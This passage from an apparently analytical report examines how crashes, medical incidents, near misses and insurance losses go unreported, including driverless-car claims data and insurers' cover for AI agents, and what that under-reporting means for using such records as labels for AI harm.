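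About 10% of injured drivers said that nobody had reported the crash, compared with 49% of injured pedestrians. Only 53 pedestrians answered, so their true figure could be anywhere from 30% to 68%, but even 30% is about three times the drivers' rate. Pedestrians under 35 were about half as likely as older ones to say that the police had a report, and pedestrians with no education beyond high school were about half as likely as those who had been to college. A model that uses police data to identify dangerous roads would therefore underestimate the danger in places where cars hit young pedestrians.

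Respondents mostly said they had not reported a crash because the damage or injuries were not serious enough. Unreported crashes did cost less. The median repair bill was $762, compared with $2,000 for reported crashes, and the median medical bill was $205, compared with $1,875. Very few people said they had not reported a crash because they had no licence or insurance, but NHTSA suspects that some were unwilling to admit this on the telephone.

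The 29.3% figure may be too low, because people forget minor crashes and the interviewers did not check whether the police had a report when people said they did. Researchers in a similar survey in 1981 looked for the police reports that people said existed and could not find about half of them. NHTSA also describes a study that did not rely on memory, because it put cameras in the cars of 109 drivers. It recorded 82 crashes, of which 67 were unreported. Of the 82, 49 were trivial, such as running over a curb. Without those, 18 of the remaining 33 crashes, or 55%, were unreported.

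The official estimates for 2019 are close to that. *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023) puts the unreported share of all crashes at 53.2%. For damage-only crashes it draws on insurers' records, which contain many more damaged vehicles than the survey or the police data. The table shows its estimates by severity next to those for 2010, which *2019 Louisiana Crash Cost Estimates* reprints.

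| Outcome | Unreported, 2010 | Unreported, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles in damage-only crashes | 59.7% | 59.7% |
| Minor injuries | 25.4% | 33.9% |
| Moderate injuries | 19.9% | 27.2% |
| Serious injuries | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Severe injuries, critical injuries and deaths | 0% | 0% |

Blincoe and colleagues did not run a new survey. They reused the 2010 rates and multiplied the unreported injuries by 1.51 to allow for injured passengers whom the telephone survey had not counted. That adjustment accounts for essentially all of the increase in the table, so the increase is not evidence that people became less willing to report injuries. For minor injuries in 2010, there were 0.34 unreported cases for each reported one. Multiplying by 1.51 gives 0.51 unreported cases for each reported one, which is an unreported share of 34%.

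Some crashes go unrecorded even when someone calls the police, because many states require a report only above a certain amount of damage. The threshold was $300 in Arizona and $3,000 in Vermont. The same minor crash can therefore be recorded in Arizona but not in Vermont, and a model trained on both states' records would learn that Arizona has more minor crashes.

### Why people report even fewer near misses

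A trigger tool looks for traces of an injury, and the crash survey asked about injuries and damage, so neither can count near misses. Nobody has a figure for near misses comparable to the Dutch 3.6%, only counts of those that were reported. *The impact of a standardized incident reporting system in the perioperative setting* (Heideveld-Chevalking, Calsbeek and colleagues, 2014) covers three years of voluntary reports about surgery at a Dutch university hospital. Staff reported 1,263 near misses during a period with 67,360 operations, or one for every 53. In one near miss, the headrest of an operating table came loose and the anaesthetist caught the patient's head in time.

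The same staff reported 1,300 "adverse events", which at this hospital included events that could have caused harm but did not. Only 414 of the 1,300 affected a patient. If the other 886 count as near misses, the total number of reported near misses is 2,149, or one for every 31 operations. With or without those 886, the count covers only reported near misses, so the actual number is unknown.

Most near misses probably go unreported, for several reasons. A near miss has no victim, and three of the four systems in the Dutch record review depended on a patient or relative to complain or file a claim. A patient may never learn that a nurse intercepted a wrong dose. Near misses also leave no visible damage that anyone has to explain, and a successful catch can look like proof that the safeguards work.

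Often the only person who knows about a near miss is the one who made the mistake. Reporting it creates evidence against them, while staying silent carries almost no risk, unlike after an injury, which a colleague or the family may discover. Christiaans-Dingelhoff and colleagues list fear of discipline and lawsuits, embarrassment, and uncertainty about what counts as reportable among the reasons medical staff do not report even actual injuries.

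*Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* (Beecham, Brady and colleagues, 2025) covered 15 studies from seven countries and identified the under-reporting of near misses as a substantial gap. The barriers it lists include workload, fear of consequences and a lack of feedback, though it does not measure how much each one matters. Together, these barriers suggest that a near miss is more likely to be recorded if several people saw it, or if it reflects badly on a piece of equipment rather than on the person writing the report.

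### Aviation's confidential reports

Aviation has done more than most industries to remove the fear of reporting, and its system is a natural model for proposals to collect near misses involving AI. In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly cleared the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning other airlines. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976 to provide one.

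The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, funds the system, but NASA runs it so that pilots do not have to report their mistakes to the agency that can suspend their licences. Reporters give their names so that NASA's analysts can call them with questions. NASA then returns the identifying part of the form as a receipt and removes identifying details from the account before adding it to the public database. The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who filed it. If the FAA learns of the violation another way, a pilot who filed within ten days can usually avoid a penalty unless the violation was deliberate. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

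The protection makes reporting safer, but it also affects what people report. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude while a controller is watching on radar has a strong reason to file, because the FAA may already know, whereas a pilot whose mistake nobody saw has much less to gain. If controllers get better at spotting such mistakes, reports may increase even if flying is no more dangerous than before.

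This is partly why NASA warns against inferring rates or trends from its reports. People choose whether to file, and NASA does not verify most of what they write, so a count is at best a lower bound. Between 2001 and 2004, NASA tried to measure actual rates by having interviewers telephone thousands of airline pilots and ask about specific kinds of event. But in 2009 the US National Research Council advised against using the published answers to calculate rates, so the survey provides no reliable figure for how many events go unreported.

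### Whether people reliably report severe harm

Missing reports would matter less if they concerned only trivial events, and the crash data partly support this, since the unreported share falls steadily as severity increases. However, the zeros at the bottom of the table are weaker evidence than they look because they rest on an assumption. Blincoe and colleagues write that virtually all injuries at those levels "are believed to be reported to police". This is reasonable for deaths, because a fatal crash is hard to overlook and NHTSA keeps a separate census of fatal crashes. The survey was too small to test the assumption for severe injuries that people survive.

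In the American study, hospital staff left even most severe events unreported. Of the 393 events, 33 involved permanent harm, an intervention to keep the patient alive, or death. Staff had reported two of these 33, and none of the eight deaths. They had reported a smaller share of the milder events, two out of 360, but four reports are too few to establish a pattern. Classen and colleagues concluded that voluntary reporting seemed no better at finding severe events than mild ones.

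The Dutch comparison is also inconclusive about whether severity affects reporting. On a seven-point scale that ends in death, the reported events had an average severity of 5.3 and the unreported ones 4.5. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 18 reported events the test had a power of 34%, meaning that it would detect a real difference of that size only about a third of the time. A New Zealand study that Christiaans-Dingelhoff and colleagues cite found that patients were more likely to complain about severe and preventable events, though only 0.4% of adverse events there led to a complaint.

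Severe harm is probably more likely to be reported than minor harm, but severity alone does not make a report likely. Roads and hospitals seem to differ in how obvious the cause of harm is. Everyone at the scene of a serious crash knows that it happened. When a sick patient dies, the illness is a ready explanation, and the family may have no reason to suspect the treatment.

Minor harms are also substantial in total. Blincoe and colleagues estimate that unreported crashes injured 1.4 million people in 2019, about 9,000 of them seriously, and accounted for 19% of the economic cost of all crashes.

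### Whether reports can still teach causes

Defenders of reporting systems reply that reports are meant to explain how something went wrong, not to measure how often it does. Jabin (2026), in *A qualitative, multi-framework methodology for analysing health information technology–related patient safety incidents*, makes this case for failures of hospital software. He accepts that people report too little and that the quality of reports varies. But he argues that many faults appear only in everyday use, and that the serious ones are too rare for researchers to wait and watch for. A written account by someone who was there may be the only practical way to learn about them.

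This is right for a single event with a clear mechanism, such as the United crew's escape or the PocketOS deletion. The argument is weaker when the question is which causes matter most, because under-reporting affects which causes are recorded as well as how many events are. In the surgical incident reports that Heideveld-Chevalking and colleagues studied, staff attributed 68% of the causes to human factors and 2% to technical failure. That split may be accurate, but nurses wrote about two thirds of the reports, and a nurse can see a colleague skip a step more easily than a flaw in a machine's design. Jabin himself cites research in which staff debriefings raised problems with teamwork and organisation, while incident reports more often concerned care processes and patient flow. In the Dutch record review, a hospital that read only its staff reports would have learned about ten adverse events,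 most of them judged preventable, and missed eight others that only patients had raised.

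## Why insured people leave losses unclaimed

Policyholders absorb some losses that their insurer would have covered, because filing a claim has a cost that can exceed the payment when the loss is small. These losses never enter the insurer's data, so the record is incomplete even though payment gives people an incentive to file that hospital reports lack.

### The decision to file

If a ball breaks a window and the repair costs $1,200, a homeowner with a $1,000 deductible, the part of each loss that the policy leaves them to pay, would get $200 from the insurer. Filing the claim takes effort, such as collecting repair estimates, and the insurer may respond by raising the premium or refusing to renew the policy. A homeowner who would give up $200 to avoid that effort and risk is better off paying for the whole repair. After a $50,000 fire, the same policy would pay $49,000, and almost anyone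 would file.

The expected rise in premium depends on the kind of loss as well as its size. The financial-planning researcher Tharp quotes American figures from 2014, when a single claim on a home policy raised the premium by an average of 2% for weather damage and 14% for liability, meaning injury or damage to someone else. On a $1,100 premium, those increases would total $110 and $770 over the five years Tharp assumes they last. Insurers charge more after a liability claim because it is more likely to indicate carelessness, so policyholders have the strongest reason not to report losses they may have caused themselves. People who claim against another party, as in medical malpractice or a crash with a driverless car, do not have this reason to stay silent, because they do not pay the higher premium.

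### Estimating a threshold that nobody observes

*Modeling the "Pseudodeductible" in Insurance Claims Decisions* (Braun, Fader and colleagues, 2006) introduced the term pseudodeductible for the loss size below which a policyholder does not file a claim. This threshold is unobserved and is higher than the deductible in the contract. The homeowner with the broken window files only if their pseudodeductible is below $1,200.

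A household's claims are the result of three processes: how often losses occur, how large they are, and whether the household files them. To separate these, Braun and colleagues assumed that each household has its own average number of losses per year, λ, and files every loss above its pseudodeductible, D. If F(D) is the share of losses smaller than D, then

claims per year = λ × (1 − F(D)).

The second factor is the household's average recording propensity, so the number of claims alone cannot show whether a household has few losses or files few of them. The sizes of the claims provide more information. If f is the density of all losses, the density of the claims is

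g(y) = f(y) / (1 − F(D)) for y ≥ D, and zero below D.

Statisticians call this a truncated distribution. Everything below D is missing, and the division scales up the rest to total 100%. For example, if a household has a pseudodeductible of $1,000 and losses of $100, $200, $300, $400, $600, $900, $1,500, $3,000, $6,000 and $20,000, it files claims for only the last four. Its median loss is $750, but its median claim is $4,500.

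State Farm, the largest seller of home insurance in the United States, gave the researchers its records for six midwestern states from 1998 to 2003. They fitted their models to 3,267 homes that State Farm had insured throughout, and kept another 3,267 for testing. Nearly 60% of the households had filed no claim in six years. One model assumed that households file every loss above the deductible, and estimated a median loss of $1,248. The model that fitted best made each household's threshold for filing a multiple of its deductible, and estimated a median loss of $456. The second estimate is lower, though based on the same claims, because it allows for small losses that nobody filed, including many below the deductible.

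The best-fitting model also sorted households into types. The table gives the model's estimates for the main types, with thresholds calculated for a $500 deductible. The researchers fixed the first type's threshold at the deductible.

| Share of households | Losses in six years | Filing threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 1.3 | $500 |
| 21% | 1.4 | $635 |
| 18% | 1.9 | $1,005 |
| 4% | 2.7 | $1,470 |
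| 9% | 2.8 | $2,495 |
| 21% | 3.5 | $7,320 |

Households with more losses appear to be more selective about filing. Braun and colleagues suggest that people who have already filed expect another claim to bring a large premium increase or a cancellation. If so, an insurer cannot judge a household's risk by counting its claims. In the model, one household with no claims had a 29% chance of belonging to the types with frequent losses and high thresholds. The size of the smallest claim helps to tell the types apart. A household whose only claim was for $506 cannot have a high threshold. Another, whose only claim was for $34,840, had a 32% chance of belonging to the type in the last row.

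Thresholds also seem to rise after a claim. After adjusting for inflation, a household's second claim was on average $114 larger than its first, and 53% of repeat claims were larger than the one before. A model that let thresholds change after each claim reproduced this pattern, but one with fixed thresholds could not. Suppose a household with a threshold of $800 files a claim for $1,200, raises its threshold to $1,500, pays for a $1,000 loss itself and then files a claim for $2,500. Someone who sees only the claims might infer that the household's losses are steadily growing, because the smaller loss between them was never claimed.

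### What the estimates depend on

Braun and colleagues did not observe unclaimed losses, so they inferred them by fitting a curve to the filed losses and extending it below each household's threshold. This works only if loss sizes follow the same distribution in every household, as the model assumes, because small claims from some households can then be used to estimate the unclaimed losses of others. If the owners of an expensive house file only large claims because their repairs are always expensive, the model will wrongly infer that they leave many small losses unclaimed.

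The result that best supports the model concerns small claims. The version without pseudodeductibles overpredicted the share of households filing claims under $500, while the best-fitting version came close to the true share. But a loss curve with fewer small losses might also match the claims. The model also implies that 80% of households could have chosen a higher deductible, and paid a lower premium, without changing which losses they filed. This estimate relies heavily on guesswork, because most of those households filed no claims from which to estimate their thresholds.

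The model also assumes that people claim exactly what they lost. *Deductible Contracts Against Fraudulent Claims* uses claims filed with twenty insurers in Quebec in 1992 to examine what happens if they do not. A higher deductible discourages people from reporting small losses, which raises the average claim. It may also tempt them to exaggerate their losses, which would raise the average further. Attributing the whole increase to unreported small losses would then overestimate how many went unreported.

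### Asking people about the claims they did not file

Six years later, Kerr (2012), in *Exploring the Role of Pseudodeductibles in Auto Insurance Claims Reporting*, did observe forgone claims. The study used an insurance industry survey of people injured in car accidents, which asked those who had decided not to claim from their own insurer why. Their reasons included the small amount at stake and the fear of a higher premium. This confirms, at least by people's own account, that pseudodeductibles exist. Cover for injuries usually has no deductible, so these people were forgoing payment from the first dollar of their losses.

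Fox Business' *Fear of Filing a Car Insurance Claim* reports Kerr's finding that people were more likely to file for larger losses, as Braun and colleagues had assumed. People with no earlier accidents and those with two or more were the most reluctant to file, and those with exactly one were the least. Kerr suggests that people with a clean record want to protect it, while those with several claims fear that one more will raise their premiums. Braun and colleagues' steady rise in thresholds fits only the increase in reluctance from one earlier accident to two or more. The two studies cover different kinds of insurance, so they need not conflict, but a correction based on one kind might not work for the other.

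Kerr also found that women and people under 55 were more reluctant to file than men and older people. The training data for a model built on such claims would therefore include too few injuries to younger women, even if accidents hurt everyone equally.

### How bonus-malus pricing creates a threshold

Many car insurers publish the penalty for a claim in advance. In a bonus-malus system, the insurer lowers a driver's premium after claim-free periods and raises it after a claim, usually by moving the driver between numbered classes. *Bonus-Malus Systems* describes these systems as common in most of Europe and Asia and in parts of Latin America and Africa. They let insurers charge more to drivers who have more accidents, and they give all drivers a reason to be careful.

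Traditional bonus-malus systems, which adjust premiums according to past claims, count claims but ignore their size (Ragulina, 2017, *Bonus-malus systems with different claim types and varying deductibles*). A claim for a scratched bumper therefore raises the premium as much as a claim for a wrecked car, so drivers pay for the scratch themselves. Actuaries call this "hunger for bonuses". According to Charpentier, David and Elie (2017), in *Optimal Claiming Strategies in Bonus Malus Systems and Implied Markov Chains*, insurers commonly suggest that drivers about to report a small loss first work out whether the claim is worth the higher premium. One of the three researchers had recently received this suggestion.

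Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Underreporting and Competitive Equilibrium*, worked out the best threshold for a policyholder who wants to minimise the total cost of premiums and unreported losses. Their model has two insurers, two premium classes and no deductible. If there is only one insurer, or if both charge the same, the result reduces to

threshold = discount factor × (higher premium − lower premium).

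The formula is simple because whether a driver files a claim this year affects only next year's premium. A driver who files will be in the expensive class next year, and one who doesn't will be in the cheap class, whichever class they are in now. Their class in the year after that depends only on whether they file next year.

Suppose a driver's premium next year will be 1,000 after reporting a loss and 600 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.95, a payment due next year counts for 95% of its amount, so these premiums are worth 950 and 570 today. A driver who hides the loss saves 950 − 570 = 380 in premiums but has to pay for the loss, so hiding is cheaper for any loss below 380. With a deductible of 500 at both premium levels, the threshold would rise to 880, because the driver would pay the first 500 either way.

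Suppose there is no deductible and policyholders claim only losses above 380. Suppose also that losses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1,000, so small losses are common and large ones are rare. Then 1 − e^(−0.38), or about 32%, of losses fall below 380 and go unreported. The average reported loss is 1,380, because in an exponential distribution the losses above any threshold exceed it, on average, by the overall mean. An insurer that treated the claims as a complete record would underestimate the number of losses by about a third and overestimate their average size by 38%.

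The 32% depends on the numbers chosen, and the premium gap in this example is wide. The penalty multiplies the premium by 1.67, whereas Liang and colleagues put the multiplier between 1.2 and 1.5 in most systems. In their numerical example, the expensive class costs 25% more, premiums are around 35, and the average loss is about 141. The threshold is then between 8 and 9, and only about 4% of losses go unreported. A driver who reasons this way always has some losses to hide under bonus-malus pricing, but the share can be small.

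### Why the threshold keeps moving

Liang and colleagues' model has the same threshold in both classes only because it has just two classes. Charpentier and colleagues describe a system with three classes, in which a claim moves a driver up one class and a claim-free year moves them down one. Suppose the premiums are 600, 800 and 1,000, and the driver looks only one year ahead and ignores discounting. A driver in the middle class will pay 1,000 after a claim and 600 without one, so their threshold is 400. A driver in the cheapest class will pay 800 or 600, and one in the most expensive class will pay 1,000 or 800, so the threshold for both is 200. A dent that costs 300 to repair therefore enters the record unless the driver is in the middle class. A driver who also considered later years would have different thresholds, but they would still vary by class.

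Whether a driver reports a loss also depends on when it happens. Enzi and Thonhauser (2026), in *To report or not to report*, model a five-year contract in which a driver who reports a claim moves to the expensive class at once and returns to the cheap one after two years without another. In their numerical example, the average claim is 1 and a driver has one accident a year on average. A driver in the expensive class who has gone 1.6 years without reporting a claim has less than five months to wait for the cheaper premium, and reports only losses above about 0.15, which leaves roughly 14% of losses unreported. Closer to the end of the contract, the same driver also reports smaller losses, because too little time is left to benefit from the cheaper class.

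The pattern over time is different in Brazil. *Estratégia ótima para declarar perdas no mercado de seguros de automóveis* found that drivers file more claims in the first months of a contract, and attributes this to a lower pseudodeductible at the start. It may be lower then because a driver with most of the year left may well have another accident and lose the discount anyway, and so gains less by not claiming for the first. An analyst unaware of this incentive might conclude that people drive worse just after they buy insurance.

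Dellaert and colleagues (1993), in *Optimal claim behaviour*, report that some Dutch insurers let customers decide at the end of the year whether to pay for some of that year's claims themselves. They also cite an older hypothesis that drivers who have just lost their discount will claim whenever they can, to recover the higher premium. If that is right, making a claim lowers these drivers' threshold, the smallest loss they will claim, whereas Braun and colleagues found that the threshold usually rises after a claim. Whether it rises or falls probably depends on how much discount the driver still has to lose, which an insurer knows but a table of claims may not include.

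### How penalties change the record

If an insurer makes claims more expensive for policyholders, the number of claims will fall even if nobody becomes more careful. In the two-class example, raising the higher premium from 1,000 to 1,400 doubles the threshold to 760. The share of unreported losses rises from 32% to 53%, the number of claims falls by about a third, and the average claim rises from 1,380 to 1,760. The accidents have not changed, but someone who saw only the claims would conclude that they had become rarer and more serious.

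A higher penalty can also make people safer. Braun and colleagues cite Israel (2004), who found that drivers took more care as further claims became more expensive. A fall in total claims could therefore reflect safer driving or more hiding, but the number of large claims may help separate the two. In the example, drivers report every loss above 760 both before and after the change, so hiding alone would not change the number of those claims. If large claims also fell, that would suggest that drivers had become safer. This test fails if careful driving mostly prevents minor accidents.

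The same problem would arise if an insurer covered harm done by AI agents and raised a company's premium after each claim. The company would pay for the smaller losses itself, and a safety classifier trained on the insurer's claims would have few examples of them. If the insurer used the classifier to set premiums, the companies with the most recorded harm would pay the most, which could give them more reason to hide the next loss. Ragulina proposes making the penalty depend on the size of the claim, which would give people less reason to hide small losses. The American aviation reporting system goes further and protects pilots from most penalties if they report their own mistakes.

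### Whether missing small losses matters

One could reply that a record of large losses is enough, because a safety rule most needs to prevent those. The worked example partly supports this, since the hidden 32% of losses average only about 178 each and make up less than 6% of the total cost. An insurer that only needs to predict next year's payments can ignore these losses as long as people keep filing in the same way, because it will not have to pay for them.

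A threshold can also hide large losses. If Braun and colleagues' estimates are right, about a fifth of households with a $500 deductible would pay for losses of up to $7,320 themselves rather than claim. These households also have the most losses, so a rule learned from claims would underestimate risk most where it is highest.

Small losses also matter if one cause produces many of them. Suppose that water leaks cause 1,000 losses a year with an average of 300, and fires cause 50 with an average of 5,000. Leaks cost 300,000 in total and fires 250,000. If the sizes of both kinds of loss follow exponential distributions and policyholders report only losses above the threshold of 380, they report about 282 leaks, totalling about 192,000, and 46 fires, totalling about 249,000. An insurer with money for one prevention programme would choose fires based on these reports, although leaks do more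 damage.

Losses are even more likely to go unclaimed when they are spread over many people. If a faulty rounding step overcharges 10,000 renters by 30 each, the total is 300,000, but no renter has a loss worth claiming. A single customer who lost 300,000 would almost certainly file a claim.

Small losses can also give early warning of large ones. Suppose a software fault usually destroys a few files that are cheap to replace, but destroys something valuable one time in a hundred. If people claim only for the valuable losses, an average of 99 smaller ones will occur before the first claim. A developer who learned only from claims would have no example of the fault until it had caused a large loss.

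## How well claims identify harm and fault

People can file claims when no one was at fault, or even when no one was harmed. A developer who uses claims as training labels needs to know what share of them involve both harm and fault, and what share of harmful events lead to a claim. Researchers have measured both shares most thoroughly for medical malpractice.

### Negligent injuries that led to no claim

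The best-known comparison comes from the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which covered patients in New York hospitals in 1984. *Relation Between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Localio, Lawthers and Brennan, 1991) matched the records of 31,429 patients with a statewide file of malpractice claims. As in the Dutch hospital study, two physicians reviewed every record that contained a warning sign. They decided whether treatment had injured the patient and, if so, whether the care had been negligent, meaning below the standard expected of doctors in that community.

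The analysis covered 280 patients with negligent injuries, of whom eight (2.9%) had filed a claim. After weighting to represent all of the state's hospital patients, the estimate was 1.53% (95% confidence interval 0 to 3.2%). A negligent injury therefore had a recording propensity of about 0.015 in the claims file.

The study also estimated that there were 27,179 negligent injuries in the whole state and 3,570 claims, or 7.6 injuries for each claim. It is tempting to conclude that one negligent injury in 7.6, about 13%, led to a claim. That would be true only if every claim concerned a negligent injury. In general,

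share of negligent injuries claimed = (claims / negligent injuries) × share of claims that concern a negligent injury.

The first factor on the right is 0.13, so the left side can equal 1.53% only if about 12% of the claims concerned a negligent injury. The share was also low in the sample. Of the 47 claims in the main analysis, the physicians found a negligent injury in eight (17%), an injury from treatment without negligence in 13, and no injury from treatment in 26.

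As a label for negligence, a claim thus had a recall of about 1.5% and a precision of 17%. Claims were still informative. Only about 1% of all patients had a negligent injury, so a claimant was roughly 17 times as likely as the average patient to have one. According to *Reconsidering the Harvard Medical Practice Study Conclusions* (2005), the Harvard researchers told the state that claims might be an efficient way to screen for negligence. A developer could likewise use claims to choose which cases to investigate before labelling them.

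### What the critics' objections change

Anderson argues in *An "Epidemic" of Medical Malpractice?* that the Harvard physicians found negligence too readily. Anderson chaired a national malpractice insurer, which benefits if fewer patients sue, but the objection is based on the study's own figures. At least one of the two physicians saw an error in 58% of the injuries, while only about 28% met the study's criteria for negligence. A second team reviewed 318 of the records and found about as many injuries as the first, but not the same ones.

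The Harvard researchers reported that the two teams agreed about negligence in 93% of the records. Reviewers considered negligence only after finding an injury, so most of that agreement came from records in which neither team assessed negligence. *Reconsidering the Harvard Medical Practice Study Conclusions* puts agreement at 73%, because the teams disagreed in 21 of the 79 records where the question arose.

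Such disagreement could have inflated the number of negligent injuries, including those that led to no claim. But even if half of the 280 injuries were wrongly classified as negligent and all eight claims came from the other half, the share claimed would rise from 2.9% to 5.7% before weighting, leaving about 94% of negligent injuries without a claim.

The estimate that most claims were unfounded is much less certain. The physicians worked from hospital charts, which may show faultless treatment of a cancer that a clinic should have found a year earlier. Of the 14 claims in which they looked for an injury and found none, seven alleged a failure to diagnose. The Harvard researchers also listed 17 borderline claims, including some on which the two physicians disagreed. Counting all 17 as negligent would raise the share of claims involving negligence from 17% to about 50%.

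Counting those 17 would also raise the share of negligent injuries that led to a claim, but only to 8.4% before weighting. Even that figure is too high, because an equally lenient review would find more borderline cases among patients who never claimed. The evidence that claims miss most negligent injuries is therefore much stronger than the evidence that most claims are baseless.

Anderson also points out that over half of the injuries healed within a month, and that others happened to people who were already dying. Families seldom seek compensation in either situation, which helps explain the low rate of claims. A rule learned from claims would therefore be based on few examples of brief injuries or of harm to dying people.

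### Whether payment is a better label than filing

If many claims are doubtful, a developer might keep only the ones that an insurer paid. *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2006) tested how closely payment corresponds to error. Physicians reviewed 1,452 closed claims from five insurers and judged whether each involved an injury and whether a medical error had caused it.

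| Physicians' judgement | Claims | Paid | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury caused by error | 889 | 653 | 73% |
| Injury without error | 515 | 145 | 28% |
| No verifiable injury | 37 | 6 | 16% |

Of the claims in the table, 62% involved an injury caused by error, and among paid claims the share was 81%. Keeping only paid claims would remove most of the unfounded ones, but it would also discard 236 claims that did involve error, 27% of all such claims in the sample. Payment size also gives some indication of error, since paid claims averaged $521,560 when there was an error and $313,205 when there was not.

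The share of claims that involved error is far higher in this study than in the Harvard study, probably in part because the reviewers had the insurers' files as well as medical records. But they could also see how each claim had ended, which may have inclined them to find error where the insurer had paid. They agreed with each other only moderately well, and less well about missed diagnoses. Because the study began with claims, it could not count errors that never led to a claim.

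The Harvard researchers followed their claims until they were resolved and found little relation between negligence and payment. But they had only 51 claims, so the larger study is better evidence that payment and error are related.

Insurers also pay when they believe nobody was at fault. In one of the Harvard claims, the care had met the standard, but the patient had suffered a severe neurological injury and the insurer expected a jury to award compensation. *Reconsidering the Harvard Medical Practice Study Conclusions* calculates from an older study of anaesthesia that insurers had paid 163 claims in which the care was appropriate. In 104 of them the injury was not disabling, and the median payment for such injuries was under $15,000, which can be less than the cost of a defence.

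### Claims against driverless cars

Insurance claims have also been used to assess an AI system's safety. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re to compare third-party liability claims against its cars with those against human drivers in the same areas. In these claims, someone outside the policy demands payment for damage or injury. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the human benchmark over 25.3 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, as summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026). When Waymo (2024) restricted the comparison to people driving cars from 2018 to 2021 with modern safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

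The percentage reductions are based on nine property damage claims and two injury claims, compared with about 75 and 25 expected for human drivers over the same distance. If the human figures are exact, the 95% range due to chance alone is about 77% to 95% for the reduction in property claims and 71% to 99% for the reduction in injury claims. Two more injury claims would have lowered the injury reduction from 92% to 84%.

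The comparison also assumes that people are as likely to claim against a driverless car as against a human driver. Let p_robot be the probability that a crash for which the driverless car is responsible leads to a claim, and p_human the same probability for a human driver. If there are no unfounded claims,

observed ratio = true ratio × (p_robot / p_human).

An 88% reduction means the observed ratio of driverless to human claim rates is 0.12. If people are twice as likely to file a claim against the driverless car as against a human driver, the true ratio is 0.06, and the car is safer than it looks. If they are half as likely, the true ratio is 0.24. The car would be only as safe as a human driver if people were about one eighth as likely to claim against it.

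The driverless car will probably face more claims, for several reasons. Its owner is easy to identify and can afford to pay. A human driver may offer cash at the roadside to protect a no-claims discount, but an empty car has nobody in it to make that offer. The car's cameras may help the other driver prove what happened. *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* found that judges rated identical injuries as more serious when a self-driving car had caused them. If lawyers expect that reaction, they have more reason to bring such a claim.

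People might also have reasons to file fewer claims against a driverless car. Its video can prove that it was at fault, but can also clear it, which would discourage doubtful claims that people might still bring against a human driver. The company could also pay for minor damage directly, without involving an insurer. Nobody seems to have measured how likely people are to file a claim in either case. Overall, it seems more plausible that they are more likely to claim against the driverless car, which would put the true ratio below 0.12. A bias large enough to erase the difference is hard to believe.

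Injury claims are also harder to interpret because driverless taxis often travel empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that 52.1% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passenger. In one of the paper's comparisons, someone was hurt in 28% of all driverless crashes, 44% of driverless crashes with a passenger on board, and 66% of human-driven crashes. Empty seats thus accounted for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven crashes. The effect on liability claims is probably smaller, because a driver who causes a crash cannot claim against their own liability cover. Having fewer people in the car does reduce injuries, but it isn't evidence that the software drives better.

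### Checking the claims against crash reports

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a newer comparison, uses crash reports instead of claims. The researchers work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund. American regulators require companies to report crashes of automated vehicles even if the damage is trivial, while records for human drivers contain only crashes reported to the police. To make the two comparable, the researchers read the companies' accounts and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% of the crashes definitely or possibly met that test. On this basis, the crash rate of Waymo's driverless cars was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years.

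The 68% is smaller than the 88% in the claims data partly because the two records count different events. Liability claims depend on fault, while crash reports include cases where someone else hit the driverless car. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40% less often than human drivers but ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often. The driver behind is usually at fault in a rear-end crash, so the 91% is more comparable to the 88% from liability claims, and the two figures are close. Because the records were collected differently, this agreement is some evidence that the result does not come from filing habits, though it covers only one type of crash.

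Crash reports make both human drivers and driverless cars look safer than they are, because many drivers do not report crashes that a reasonable person would, and the driverless car companies' written accounts omit facts. Jang had a language model apply a similar test to these accounts and compared the results with boxes that the companies had ticked on the same forms. In 46% of the crashes where a form listed a police agency, the model classified the crash as one where nobody would have called the police, because the written account did not mention them. The same happened in 18% of crashes in which an airbag had opened.

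A developer would learn little from the claims about how a car fails. Jang, in his paper on pricing, counts 648 reported Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles, or 5.6 per million. The earlier Swiss Re data contain about 0.43 claims per million miles. Although the periods differ, these rates imply roughly one claim for every 13 reported crashes. Most of those crashes were minor or somebody else's fault, but some may show how a worse crash could happen.

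Tilia Gode, Waymo's head of risk and insurance, told NBC Bay Area that claims are "not a perfect metric", since insurers pay them for many reasons besides responsibility, but considered them a very good one. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that an association of American insurers is more cautious and wants credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of losses before insurers price automated miles differently from human ones.

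### When the policy does not mention AI

Insurers can easily tell when a claim involves a driverless taxi, but they may pay for harm involving most other AI systems without recording that AI played a part. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) reports that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in cyber, professional liability and general liability policies that neither name nor exclude AI. Insurers call this silent cover.

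Suppose a company loses its database as PocketOS did and claims for lost income under a cyber policy. The adjuster has to establish that the data were lost and that the policy covers the loss. If the policy pays the same whether an employee or an AI agent deleted the data, the adjuster has little reason to ask which it was. The insurer may then record the claim as an accidental deletion. Its data would include the loss, but a developer searching them for failures of AI agents would not find this one.

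Some insurers are now removing cover for generative AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add generative AI exclusions, drafted by the insurance data company Verisk, to general liability policies. One version applies to bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. A narrower version applies only to the last of these.

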